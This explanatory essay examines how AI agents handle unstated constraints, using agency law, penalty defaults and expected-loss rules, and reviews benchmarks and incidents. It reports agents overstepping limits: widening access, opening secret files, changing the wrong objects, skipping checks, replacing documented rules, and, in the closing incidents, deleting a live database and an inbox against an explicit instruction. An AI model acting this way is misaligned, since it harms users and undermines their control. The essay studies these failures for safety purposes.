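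With complete instructions, eight leading models met all five requirements in 61% to 83% of tasks. With partial instructions, their success rates on the first attempt were 53 to 67 percentage points lower. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 64.1% to 10.9%. The models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on the first attempt when told to treat the instruction as evidence than when told to follow it literally.

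The agents often had access to the evidence they missed. The researchers examined 100 failed runs across all twelve models they tested, including four smaller ones. In 25 runs, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with its own. In another 21, the agent ran a check that displayed the violation, then left the violation unfixed.

The test covers only requirements that any reasonable owner of the project would share. For example, an agent asked to share an app can infer that strangers shouldn't see the customers' phone numbers it finds in the folder. But it can't learn from any log whether this user would prefer a link that expires on Friday or a permanent address for two hundred volunteers. Annotators judged that agents could not have inferred 47.51% of the later requirements in the incomplete coding sessions, and an agent may have to rely on the user for preferences like these.

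## Which process constraints an agent may fill in

An agent that asked about every preference it couldn't infer would save its user little time, so it needs a way to tell which gaps it may fill on its own. The gaps that matter most for security are those that allow risky choices, which Lu and colleagues sort into six kinds.

Four of the six can arise from one request in their study, "Get this project running on my machine". The agent might take more privileges, for example by changing the ownership of a protected folder so it can write there. It might widen its access to data by searching the user's other projects for a database password. It might make a lasting change, such as editing a startup file so every new terminal window uses a different version of Python. Or it might bring in untrusted software by running an installation script from an unknown website.

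The other two kinds are greater network exposure, such as opening a firewall to share an app, and destructive repair, such as deleting stored data to stop a program crashing. The kinds overlap. A permanent public address, for example, is both a lasting change and an increase in exposure.

The agent can usually reach the same goal more cautiously. To get the project running, it could install the required software in a project-local environment, a folder used only by that project, without changing the rest of the machine.

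Lu and colleagues warn that blocking a particular command may not help much, because an agent that still has to reach the goal may find an equally risky route. If it can't open the firewall, it may create a tunnel through an outside company's server, which also lets strangers in. Rules about how an agent may fill gaps in its instructions therefore have to cover kinds of choices rather than individual commands. People who work for others have faced similar gaps for centuries, and the law and customs that govern their work offer several possible sources of such rules.

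### The mover and the vase

The mover in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example is paid only to carry boxes across a room but walks around a vase in the way. The contract contains an implied term, an unwritten obligation that both sides can expect a court or their community to recognise.

Implied terms protect the mover too. A mover has to avoid breaking things but doesn't have to finish the job if the client locks the door. Both sides can work this out when they sign, so the contract can be short.

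Carrying boxes changes a room, and installing software changes a computer, so the simpler rule of changing the surroundings as little as possible fails. It also fails if the mover is short of time and can finish only by knocking over the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that many such cases have no easy answer, and that a person resolves them by predicting what the community would condemn.

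On a computer, this method settles some gaps immediately. Almost everyone would condemn an agent that deleted a user's photographs to make room for an app, or read the user's diary to find a password. The method is less helpful with the startup file, because some programmers guard theirs carefully and other users don't know they have one. People also probably haven't been using agents on their computers long enough to develop many customs about it.

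Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also distinguish learning a community's norms, which are lasting patterns in how a group behaves, from learning one person's preferences. An agent that understood every norm of office life would know not to publish customers' phone numbers, but it wouldn't know whether this user wants the link to expire on Friday. Implied terms therefore help an agent rule out plans more than they help it choose among the plans that remain.

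### What comes with the job

Agency law deals more directly with people who act on someone else's behalf. American courts often consult a summary of it, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. Section 2.02, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), allows an agent to do whatever the principal has asked for or implied. It also allows acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them.

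A driver who delivers a package across the country, for example, may buy petrol on the principal's behalf. In another of the casebook's examples, Paul hires Adam to buy first editions of gaming books. Adam may sign a purchase agreement for Paul. But the seller turns out to be Paul's nemesis from junior high school and adds a clause that sends Paul's old bullying claims to arbitration, a private alternative to court. Adam has no authority to agree to that clause, because no reasonable person would think it part of buying books.

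Whether an agent's interpretation is reasonable depends on what the agent knows. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand the request, given what the agent knows when deciding how to act. For example, if an agent knows that a user has always meant the same three colleagues by "my collaborators", it should give access to those three. Once an agent has listed the app's folder and seen a spreadsheet of customers' phone numbers, it can't reasonably plan as if the folder contained only the app.

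A Maryland case shows how a court may treat a gap in an agent's authority. Carman Dickerson looked after Carter Bradley, deposited his checks and made medical decisions for him. When he moved into a nursing home, she signed papers that included an agreement to arbitrate disputes. The home did not require the agreement for residents. After he died, his estate brought a malpractice claim, and a trial judge held the estate to the agreement because Bradley had expected Dickerson to act for him. The state's highest court reversed the decision in *Dickerson v. Longoria* (Greene, 2010). It accepted that Bradley had let her make decisions about his health and money, but found nothing to show that he had let her give up his right to a jury trial, as the agreement did.

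According to the Arkansas Court of Appeals, most state courts that have considered the question agree that an agent's authority over health care doesn't cover a separate, optional arbitration agreement. The court also refused to let a nursing home avoid this distinction by describing the agent's role more abstractly. An AI agent could justify a great deal by describing its task that way. If a user asks it to share an app with three colleagues, opening the firewall to the whole internet goes well beyond the request, but it might pass as an incidental part of "handling the deployment". An AI agent should therefore judge each step against the user's request, not a broader description of it.

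The collaborators can use the app without a public address, much as Bradley could live in the home without the arbitration agreement. That alone doesn't put a public address outside the agent's authority, because a step can be incidental to a task without being necessary. Choosing a port is incidental even though a dozen other ports would work. But when a step is optional and also gives up something important, the nursing-home cases suggest that the agent shouldn't assume the task authorizes it.

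Kolt applies these principles to AI agents. He notes that a human agent must interpret an ambiguous instruction and sometimes has a duty to ask what it means. But asking takes up the principal's time and makes delegation less worthwhile. He expects AI agents to need subtler guidance than a rule against breaking the law. One option he mentions is training agents to be uncertain about their principal's goals, so that they are more likely to ask.

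Human agents must also make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want to know. Kolt points out that it is unclear what an AI agent "knows" or should know. That uncertainty could cause serious trouble in a lawsuit, but it matters less for everyday work, because the system can log the commands the agent ran and the agent can report from the log.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, object to applying agency law directly to AI agents because rules that control people through incentives and penalties are a poor fit for software. They would treat the law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to achieve, and look for technical ways to satisfy it. This seems right, and section 2.02 remains useful under their approach. Developers can ask whether a reasonable person with the same request and information would consider a step part of the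 task, even though the agent can't hold legal authority.

Reasonable people will sometimes disagree about the answer. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) asked three computer-science students to judge what an AI agent should do in 156 short scenarios, and all three agreed in only 79. In 12 of the scenarios, the agent proposed something the user hadn't requested. For example, one user asked only for a list of the next day's calendar conflicts, and the agent proposed moving a meeting. Most of the students would have let the agent go ahead in 8 of these 12 cases. They may have been more permissive than real users would be, because the scenarios were imaginary, but the result suggests that people don't always want an agent to do only what they literally asked.

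### Defaults that make somebody speak

Contract law fills many gaps with default rules. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner (1989), in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, distinguish two ways of choosing them. One is to pick the term that most parties would have wanted. If a sales contract leaves out the price, for instance, an American court will usually supply a reasonable one. The other, which they call a penalty default, is to pick a term that at least one party dislikes, which gives that party a reason to raise the subject. If the quantity is missing, the court generally won't enforce the contract, so buyers and sellers take care to write the quantity down.

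A penalty default can be especially useful when it works against the party who knows more. Ayres and Gertner discuss real-estate brokers, who know that a buyer may back out and forfeit the deposit. The seller may never have thought about this. If the default gives the seller the whole deposit, a broker who wants a share has to raise the possibility with the seller.

The first kind of default suits the choice of port, which the agent can make itself because most users would accept any free one. The second suits the public address, because the user may not know that an address can be permanent, but the agent does. If the app stays off the public internet by default, an agent that wants to publish it has to raise the subject. Under the opposite default, the app would become public unless the user objected, which a user who had never heard of the option would have no reason to do.

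An AI agent loses no money under a penalty default, so it doesn't have the broker's incentive. The default instead withholds permission, so the agent must either ask or find another plan. If it finds another plan, an expiring link would be a good outcome, but a tunnel through an outside server would show that the default was written too narrowly.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Some gaps have no obvious implied term or default. The agent can then weigh a question much as a user weighs an extra clause, with *p* now standing for the chance that the user would object to the agent's choice and *c* for the minutes it takes the user to answer. *L* is still the number of minutes a mistake would waste. The agent should act without asking if

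*p* × *L* < *c*.

Suppose answering a question takes the user one minute. A project-local environment has a 2% chance of annoying the user, who could delete it in two minutes. The expected loss is 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 minutes, which is less than the minute a question would take, so the agent should go ahead. A public address has a 30% chance of being unwelcome, and cleaning up after a leak would take 600 minutes. The expected loss is 0.3 × 600 = 180 minutes, so the agent should ask.

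The 30% figure is a guess, but the answer hardly depends on it. With 600 minutes at risk, the agent should ask unless the chance of an objection is below one in 600. For the environment, it should ask only if an objection is more likely than not.

Designers of interactive software have long made such comparisons. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that classic "mixed-initiative" interfaces, in which a person and a program share control, used expected utility to choose between acting, talking to the user and doing nothing. The paper's own framework also has an "assist" mode, in which the agent offers something the user can reject, such as a draft. For example, an agent could write the new firewall rule but leave it switched off until the user has read it.

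The agent can also act first and then tell the user. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the user would object to a change in the startup file. The user can reverse the change in three minutes if the agent reports it, but may otherwise spend an hour working out why another program has stopped working. Reading one line of a report takes about six seconds, or 0.1 minutes. The table gives the user's expected time for each approach in minutes, assuming that an answer to a question always prevents the mistake.

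| Choice | Fill in without a report | Fill in and report | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project-local environment | 0.04 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Edited startup file | 6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Public address | 180 | 180.1 | 1 |

The change to the startup file is worth reporting because a user who knows about it can easily undo it. The environment isn't worth mentioning. Reporting the public address doesn't help if strangers copy the data before the user reads the report.

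Users seem to value this middle course. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, found that participants cared about being able to undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened. It recommends making important actions easier to review without constantly interrupting people.

Before asking, the agent can also look for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for missing information or submit a question to a person who isn't always available. The best policy is to ask after a certain number of searches have failed. That number rises slowly with the fee for submitting a question. In the paper's example, the agent asks at once if the fee is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

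The agent may keep searching while it waits for a reply. Another search is then worthwhile if it costs less than

*q* × (*η* + *w*/*a*),

where *q* is the chance that the search succeeds, *η* is the cost of getting an answer from the person, 1/*a* is the expected number of periods before the person is free, and *w* is the cost of waiting for one period. If the search has a 20% chance of success, the answer costs 1 minute and the expected wait costs 9, the search is worth up to 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes.

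For the collaborators request, the agent might find the colleagues' names in the project's notes and not need to ask the user. It is much less likely to find a note in which the user agrees to a public address.

### Choices that need permission anyway

Pochampally distinguishes between asking for a fact and asking for permission. An agent that asks which of two files called final_report.pdf the user means needs a fact. An agent that asks whether it may permanently delete a file needs permission, which can be necessary "even when every fact is known".

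One of Pochampally's examples is the instruction "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." An agent may reasonably move a generated thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days. Permanently deleting the thumbnail on the same instruction would be harder to justify.

The expected-loss rule can explain this example, because permanent deletion increases *L*. But on a stricter view, some choices need permission no matter how small the expected loss is. The strongest candidates are choices that expand the agent's own authority or expose other people to harm.

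The Maryland opinion supports the case about authority. In it, Greene repeats the principle that agents can't enlarge their authority through their own acts without some assent from the principal. An AI agent might calculate that making itself an administrator has an expected loss of 0.9 minutes, just under the time lost by asking a question, and go ahead. It would then be using its own estimate to decide how much power it should have.

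The agent's estimate of the chance of an objection may also be poor. With 600 minutes at stake, the expected loss is 0.6 minutes if that chance is 0.1% and 3 minutes if it is 0.5%. The agent should act in the first case and ask in the second, but hardly anyone could tell such small chances apart. New powers can outlast the task. An agent that becomes an administrator to install one program can use the same rights next week for something else, so *L* would have to include every later misuse.

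The expected-loss rule leaves out harm to other people, because *p* and *L* cover only the user's objections and lost time. A careless user might never object to publishing customers' phone numbers, in which case *p* is zero and the rule allows the agent to publish them. Adding the customers' losses to *L* would improve the rule, but asking the user still wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the user may have no right to agree on the customers' behalf.

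A defender can also reply that asking permission takes up the user's time. If the agent must ask every time it uses administrator's rights, the user loses forty minutes to forty harmless installations. Whoever decides which choices need permission has to weigh that lost time against the harm the questions prevent.

This reply is persuasive as a case for weighing the downsides once for a whole kind of choice, with time to think, but it gives much less support to an agent that weighs them again at every step while trying to finish a task. Agents may also handle a written list better than a judgement call, since the models Pochampally tested on explicit rules followed them almost perfectly.

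An agent doesn't need to ask permission again for a use of power the user has already agreed to. If a user gives an agent the administrator password to install a database, the agent doesn't have to ask about each file the installer writes. But it enlarges its authority if it uses the password to read another person's files or to create a second administrator account for itself. A user can also approve a whole task at once, provided the agent's question describes what it intends to do.

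The two views can be combined. The framework in *Proactive Service Agents* weighs benefits against drawbacks such as interruptions and mistakes, but it also uses a verified record to define a set of permitted actions, which always includes doing nothing. An agent designed this way could freely weigh the drawbacks of permitted actions, but would need the user's agreement for anything else.

### Testing both views on the collaborators' app

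Suppose the collaborators are three colleagues named in the project's notes. The agent could send each of them a password-protected link that expires on Friday. If there is a 10% chance that the user would want something different, and changing it would take five minutes, the expected loss is half a minute. The links are also acceptable under the permission view, because they expose the app only to the people the user named, and the user asked for those people to have access. The agent should send the links and tell the user the expiry date.

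Under either view, the agent should ask before it creates a public address. When Lu and colleagues repeatedly gave OpenClaw this request, its plans consistently went beyond a temporary link and involved shared hosting, encrypted connections, new user accounts and a reverse proxy (a server that passes outside traffic on to the app). The encryption is easy to defend as incidental to sharing an app safely, but it is harder to justify moving the app to shared hosting when three people could manage with a link.

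The views may lead to different decisions when the user is away. Suppose the colleagues need the app tonight and the user won't reply for eight hours. If waiting would mean losing the full 480 minutes, publishing the app, with its expected loss of 180 minutes, looks better, but on the permission view the agent should not publish it.

The agent can avoid most of this conflict by considering other plans. The expiring link gives the colleagues access tonight, with an expected loss of half a minute, so the agent doesn't have to choose between publishing and waiting. If no narrower plan works, perhaps because the company's network blocks such links, the agent should wait. The estimate of 180 minutes leaves out the harm to customers whose phone numbers are in the folder, and the colleagues can recover from a wasted evening more easily than the customers can recover from a leak.

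The views can also differ about a user with a long record. Suppose the user has put ten earlier apps at public addresses and shared the addresses with the office. The chance of an objection might now be 0.1%, which gives an expected loss of 0.6 minutes, so the agent should act. Under the permission view, the agent still needs some form of assent. But Greene notes that a court in Maryland may infer an agent's authority from conduct, including the principal's acquiescence. A user who has knowingly relied on ten public addresses has arguably shown that the eleventh is acceptable, provided the new app is much like the others and its folder doesn't contain something like customers' phone numbers.

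If the collaborators are two hundred volunteers, the agent should ask how long they will need the app, even if it follows the cautious plan. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they need access beyond Friday, and that sending everyone a new link and answering the confused replies would take an hour. The expected loss from not asking is 12 minutes. This question asks only for a fact, but if the answer is "until next summer", the agent will probably also have to ask for permission. It could save the user an interruption by combining the two: "Will the volunteers need this after Friday? If so, may I set up a permanent address with a login?"

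### Sorting the six kinds

Each of Lu and colleagues' six kinds has a mild version that is part of ordinary work, so none belongs entirely in one group. The table sorts examples of each kind by how the agent should handle them.

| Kind of choice | Fill in | Fill in and report | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| More privileges | Use rights the user gave it for this task | Make one of the project's own scripts executable | Become an administrator or take over a protected folder |
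| Wider data access | Read the project's files | Read a settings file elsewhere that the project refers to | Search other projects for passwords |
| Lasting changes | Create files inside the project | Edit the user's startup file and keep a copy of the old one | Change login or startup settings for the whole machine |
| Greater network exposure | Run the app so that only this machine can reach it | Send an expiring link to named collaborators | Create a public address or open the firewall |
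| Untrusted software | Install a package on the project's own list | Add a widely used package inside the project | Run a script from an unknown website |
| Destructive repair | Restart the program that crashed | Restore an earlier settings file and keep the newer one | Delete the only copy of something or switch off a security check |

An agent most often needs to ask before it takes on more privileges or increases exposure, for the reasons behind the permission view. It can make most lasting changes to the user's own settings and only report them, because the user can reverse them. A change to the whole machine may affect other people who use it, and they won't see the report.

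An agent should ask before it opens anything likely to contain secrets that the task doesn't clearly require. Reading a file doesn't change it, but it can expose a secret in a way the agent can't undo. Once the agent has read a password, the password may be in its logs or on the servers of the company that runs the model. If the agent reports this afterwards, the user can change the password but can do little else.

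Untrusted software needs care because a script can usually do anything the account running it can do. Running the script may involve any of the other five kinds of choice, and the agent won't know which unless it reads the script first. Whoever wrote the project's own package list has already chosen to rely on the packages in it, though they may still be unsafe.

When making repairs, an agent can often move a choice into a milder group. It should ask before deleting a corrupted database. But if it first copies the database to another disk and checks that the copy opens, it can replace the original and report what it did. Copying might take a few minutes of computing time and some disk space, which is usually less of a burden than waking the user.

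When a plan combines several kinds, the agent should follow the strictest treatment any part requires. Lu and colleagues recommend showing the user the few pivotal steps of a plan before carrying it out, and briefly explaining why the agent thinks it needs each one. They include persistent changes among those steps, which is stricter than the table's treatment of the startup file. The extra caution takes a minute of the user's time, which would be worthwhile if users tended not to read reports.

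Permission for one plan doesn't automatically cover the next. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems keep their boundaries in place when an agent changes its plan. Suppose the user agrees to a public address with a login page, and the page then fails to load. Removing the page would let the volunteers in, but the agent can't treat that as a detail of the approved plan, because the user agreed to an address that only people with a password could use. The agent has to repair the page or ask again.

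## What agents do when constraints are left unstated

Researchers have begun to measure how often agents stop to ask when an instruction leaves out a limit. For *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared seven versions of each of 48 computing tasks, such as setting permissions on a shared folder or scheduling a meeting across time zones. One version gave complete instructions. In each of the other six, the goal, the context (such as which file holds the official sales figures) or the constraints were ambiguous or missing.

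The researchers tested five models with each of four harnesses, the software that runs a model's tools and controls what information the model sees. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 runs. For each run, software checked whether the agent had finished the task and whether it had kept to the constraints in the complete version, even if the agent had never received them.

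| Instructions | Finished the task (%) | Kept to the constraints (%) | Did both (%) | Asked a question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 |
| Missing goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 |
| Missing context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 |
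| Missing constraints | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 |

Unclear goals (averaged across ambiguous and missing goals) cut completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but reduced compliance by 73.0 points. When constraints were missing, agents finished slightly more often than with complete instructions, but none of the 2,880 runs finished the task without breaking a rule.

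A user who looked only at the finished work might notice nothing wrong. In one task, agents had to write a report from a website's access logs. DeepSeek V4 Pro produced the same report, byte for byte, in all twelve runs that the researchers compared, even though it had opened secret material in some of them.

Agents that received the constraints nearly always obeyed them, and compliance stayed above 91% even when the goal or the context was unclear. Writing a rule down therefore works well, at least in tasks as short as these, where the average run with complete instructions lasted about seven turns.

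### Why the agents' own questions would fix so little

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. Huang and colleagues instead estimated how much the answers would have helped. Whenever an agent asked for information or permission, they replaced the result of that run with the average result for the same task, model and harness under complete instructions. The estimated gain is therefore

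share of runs with a question × average improvement in those runs.

With missing goals, agents asked in 31.8% of runs, and the replacement raised success in those runs by 75.5 points, for an overall gain of about 24 points. With missing constraints, the replacement raised success almost as much, by 64.8 points, but agents asked in only 4.9% of runs, so the overall gain was about 3.2 points (0.049 × 64.8). Compliance rose only from 4.7% to 9.4%, so most violations remained. If agents had asked every time, estimated success would have been 76.5%, the same as with complete instructions.

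Even these small gains are probably overestimated. The estimate assumes that the answer supplies everything the agent lacks. It also ignores whatever the agent did before asking, so an agent that read a secret file and then asked for permission could still count as compliant.

Agents have an obvious reason to ask about a missing goal. In one task, the request named an input file but didn't say what to do with it, so an agent could do little useful work without asking. An agent that hasn't been given a rule about secret files, however, can finish its task without asking. It is in much the same position as the user who has never heard of a permanent public address.

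The harness also affected how often agents asked questions. When constraints were missing, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 25.7% of runs on the NullClaw harness and in none on OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked in 0.7% of runs on NullClaw and 9.7% on OpenClaw. Developers can apparently get some models to ask more by changing the harness, but a harness that works for one model may not work for another. The Codex harness ran in a non-interactive mode, which may have discouraged questions.

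### Whether the agents could have known the rules

A compliance rate of 4.7% is evidence of poor judgement only if the agents could have worked out the rules for themselves, and in some tasks they probably couldn't.

In the scheduling task, the agent has to find three meeting slots and draft an invitation. In the complete version, the agent may not open a validation packet, and the tool that opens it carries a warning that the packet exposes protected credentials and isn't needed. The version with missing constraints omits both the rule and the warning. The tool's description becomes "Get the complete validation packet for this task", and the request includes the instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful".

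An agent that opens the packet has arguably done as it was told, and it would probably pass agency law's reasonable-person test.

The missing-constraint score therefore combines the effects of removing a rule, removing a warning and, in tasks like this one, adding an invitation. It doesn't show how agents treat a plain omission, such as a request that never mentions the firewall. Liu and colleagues gave agents a fairer chance, because an agent could discover the omitted requirements in the project. Huang and colleagues checked that no other part of the task would restore what they had removed.

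Their ambiguous version is a better test of judgement, though still an awkward one. In the scheduling task, it forbids "clearly credential-bearing or secret material" but describes the packet as something the agent uses to complete its submission. The agent can only find out what the packet contains by opening it, which breaks the rule. Across all the tasks with ambiguous constraints, agents still complied in 46.6% of runs, so they could often follow these rules.

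In almost any of these tasks, an agent could have followed a useful rule of opening only what the task needed. The identical access-log reports show that the secret material added nothing to the result. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro used only the five main tools and its local files, and broke no rule. An agent that worked this way would obey many constraints it had never seen, although the invitation in the scheduling task could still lead it to break one.

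A cleaner experiment would delete the rule from the request, keep the accurate warning on the tool and add no invitation. If agents still opened a packet that they knew exposed credentials, their behavior would be much harder to excuse.

### Guessing which object the user means

UnderSpecBench, the test in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, is easier to interpret because the agent can often see that something is missing. It has 69 families of routine software operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or silencing an alert. The researchers based each family on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool.

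The prompts varied in three ways: how clearly they stated the action (four levels), how precisely they identified the target (four levels) and how much damage a mistake could do (two levels). This gave 32 prompts per family and 2,208 in total. The files and the correct action stayed the same throughout. The agents ran in isolated containers with confirmation prompts switched off, and software compared the state of the system before and after each run.

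An agent could cross a boundary by changing the wrong object or by doing something broader or more destructive than necessary. The researchers write in their abstract that 55.8–67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary, but in their introduction they give this range for runs in which the agent acted. Their detailed results match only the introduction, which can be confirmed by dividing the third column of this table by the second.

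| Harness and model | Acted (%) | Crossed a boundary, all runs (%) | Crossed a boundary, runs that acted (%) | Asked a question, all runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48.4 | 27.0 | 55.8 | 44.5 |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 47.7 | 27.9 | 58.5 | 38.3 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1 | 32.6 | 67.8 | 31.8 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5 | 32.2 | 56.0 | 10.5 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 83.0 | 46.3 | 55.8 | 1.7 |

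Agents crossed a boundary in 27.0–46.3% of all runs. The choice of denominator matters most for DeepSeek V4, which crossed boundaries in the largest share of all runs but tied for the smallest share of runs that acted. This is because it acted far more often than the others and almost never asked. Neither percentage predicts how often agents cross boundaries in ordinary use, because only one prompt in 32 was fully explicit.

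Agents made the most errors when the instruction was vague about which object to change. When it named a unique target, 67.9% of the runs that acted took the correct action and no other. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one" when several objects would fit, only 8.6% did, and 75.1% changed the wrong object. Vague wording about the action had a smaller effect, lowering the share of correct actions from 50.9% to 29.4%.

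An agent that finds four old branches can't infer which one the user means, but it can tell that it doesn't know and can easily ask. That makes a wrong guess here harder to excuse than opening the validation packet. Agents did ask more often as the target became vaguer, though not nearly often enough.

The agents responded much less to the possible damage. Under the expected-loss rule, an agent should act less readily when a mistake would be worse, but these agents acted in 65.5% of low-impact cases and 64.0% of high-impact ones. DeepSeek V4 is overrepresented in those totals, but weighting each row of the table equally gives a similarly small gap, 58.0% versus 55.9%.

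This comparison is weaker evidence against the agents than it seems, because it includes prompts that state the action and the target exactly. If a user clearly asks for a change to a live system, the agent should usually make it. A better measure of caution would use only the vague prompts. DeepSeek V4's results are still worrying, because it acted in 81.3% of runs with the vaguest targets, almost as often as when the target was exact (82.9%).

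The type of task mattered too. Agents did more than necessary in 14.4% of runs on tasks such as closing issues, but in 59.8% of runs on deployment and network traffic and 77.2% of runs on infrastructure. Settings in the last two categories often affect many things at once, so an agent trying to silence one alert might edit a shared rule and silence a dozen others. The infrastructure figure is uncertain because the researchers list seven such tasks in one place and count three in another.

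Each task also has only one correct action, so the scoring may occasionally penalise a sensible alternative. Nobody could intervene, so the results apply to agents working without a colleague who might point out the right branch.

### Recognising a danger and acting on it

An older experiment suggests that agents can disregard possible damage even when they are able to recognise it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, collected 328 records of simulated tasks in which an agent had done something risky. In a typical case, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help freeing up space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter.

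The researchers used each record to test models in three ways. First, they described the case in general terms and asked a model whether the action was risky. Models passed this test more than 98% of the time. When the researchers asked the same question about the detailed record, pass rates fell to between 60.3% and 88.4%. Finally, they put the model in the agent's place just before the risky step. Only 4.8% to 25.6% of the resulting actions were completely safe.

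The first test is easier than it looks because every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The last test is harder than ordinary work because the researchers chose situations in which agents had already gone wrong. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also long out of date.

The gap is still informative because simple measures closed much of it. When Tang and colleagues added safety guidelines to the prompt, GPT-4o's pass rate on the final test rose from 9.1% to 53.6%. It reached 72.3% when they instead had the same model review each proposed action using a general description of the situation. GPT-4o evidently had the information to avoid many of its mistakes but didn't apply it while carrying out the task.

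### How a narrower request changes the plan

A user may be able to narrow an agent's plan without listing the risks. The OpenClaw runs that Lu and colleagues recorded offer some qualitative evidence of this, although many were dry runs, in which the agent planned a task without carrying it out. When the researchers directed the agent to one project folder and asked for a repair, it tended to install software in a project-local environment.

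They then kept the folder and changed the goal back to giving collaborators access. The agent's plans again grew to include publishing the code, deploying the app on a shared server and distributing access to it.

Naming the folder seems to have limited where the agent would install software, but not who could use the app. A user has to limit whatever the goal encourages the agent to expand. For the collaborators' app, that is access, so "Share it with Ana, Ben and Chloe until Friday" would probably help more than naming a folder. The agent didn't carry out these plans, so they can't show what it would do if the link failed and a public address would have worked.

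### Unauthorised actions and skipped checks

A single compliance score can hide the difference between taking an action the user never authorised and skipping a check on one the user did authorise. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) give an example of each in *HINTBench*. In the first, a user asks an agent to compare three hotels, and the agent books one. In the second, a user asks the agent to transfer 5,000 yuan, and the agent sends the money without confirming the account.

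An agent makes one kind of mistake if it gives the collaborators' app a public address that nobody asked for. It makes another if the user approves an address with a login page and the agent never tests whether the page keeps strangers out. The user could prevent the first by withholding permission, but preventing the second requires a better procedure.

The high compliance rates in Huang and colleagues' experiment mostly concern the first mistake. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Flash set up a folder's permissions but left out the required validation. The scoring software marked the task as unfinished but the agent as compliant. Wang and colleagues would treat a skipped check as a safety failure if it could cause serious harm.

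Researchers assembled 596 records of agents at work, averaging 24 steps, and asked models to find the risky steps. The models were worse at catching skipped checks than steps that exceeded the user's authorisation. GPT-5.5 found and correctly labelled 17.4% of the skipped checks and 55.3% of the steps that exceeded authorisation. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 12.4% and 59.6%. Skipped checks are probably harder to spot because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing from the record. Most of the records were synthetic, so they can't show how often real agents make either mistake.

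### Newer models

Neither of the two large experiments covers the newest models. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and two versions of DeepSeek V4, but not the newer GPT-6 Astra. UnderSpecBench tested three older models, two of which, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, are small.

Models that do better on ordinary tasks may still do worse when instructions are incomplete. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna had the highest success rates of the five models with complete instructions. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, they came fourth and fifth, with 17.0% and 13.6%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash came first with 24.8%. All five scored zero when the constraints were missing.

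Newer models still make destructive mistakes. Tom's Hardware reports in *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* that the model mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it. One accident isn't enough to tell whether such mistakes have become rarer.

### A deleted database and a deleted inbox

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides software to car-rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it met an obstacle. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live data and the backups.

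*Coding Agents Are Guessing* treats this as an underspecified instruction. The user meant the agent to stay in the staging environment, but the instruction didn't enforce that limit. But Jer Crane, who runs PocketOS, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (posted as lifeof_jer) that the agent afterwards listed the specific safety rules it had violated. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, but the list suggests that somebody had given it some relevant rules.

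Even without stated constraints, the agent should have known not to delete live customer data, since hardly anyone would think a routine task in a test environment included that. By contrast, a sensible person might well open a validation packet for a meeting.

Crane put more of the blame on the surrounding systems. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Railway let a single command delete a volume and its backups without confirmation, and the agent had access to a token with broad permissions. The deletion took nine seconds, so a person watching would have had little chance to stop it.

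In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to look through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She explicitly told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting messages anyway. Yue said, in an explanation quoted on Simon Willison's blog, that the same approach had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the agent condenses its earlier conversation to make room for more, and her instruction was lost.

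The agent may therefore have lost her original instruction rather than simply ignored it. For the same reason, users can't assume that the 98.7% compliance rate applies to long tasks, since an agent that obeys a rule for seven turns may lose it after seven hundred. One safeguard, mentioned in Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*, is to keep important instructions in a separate memory file that survives compaction.

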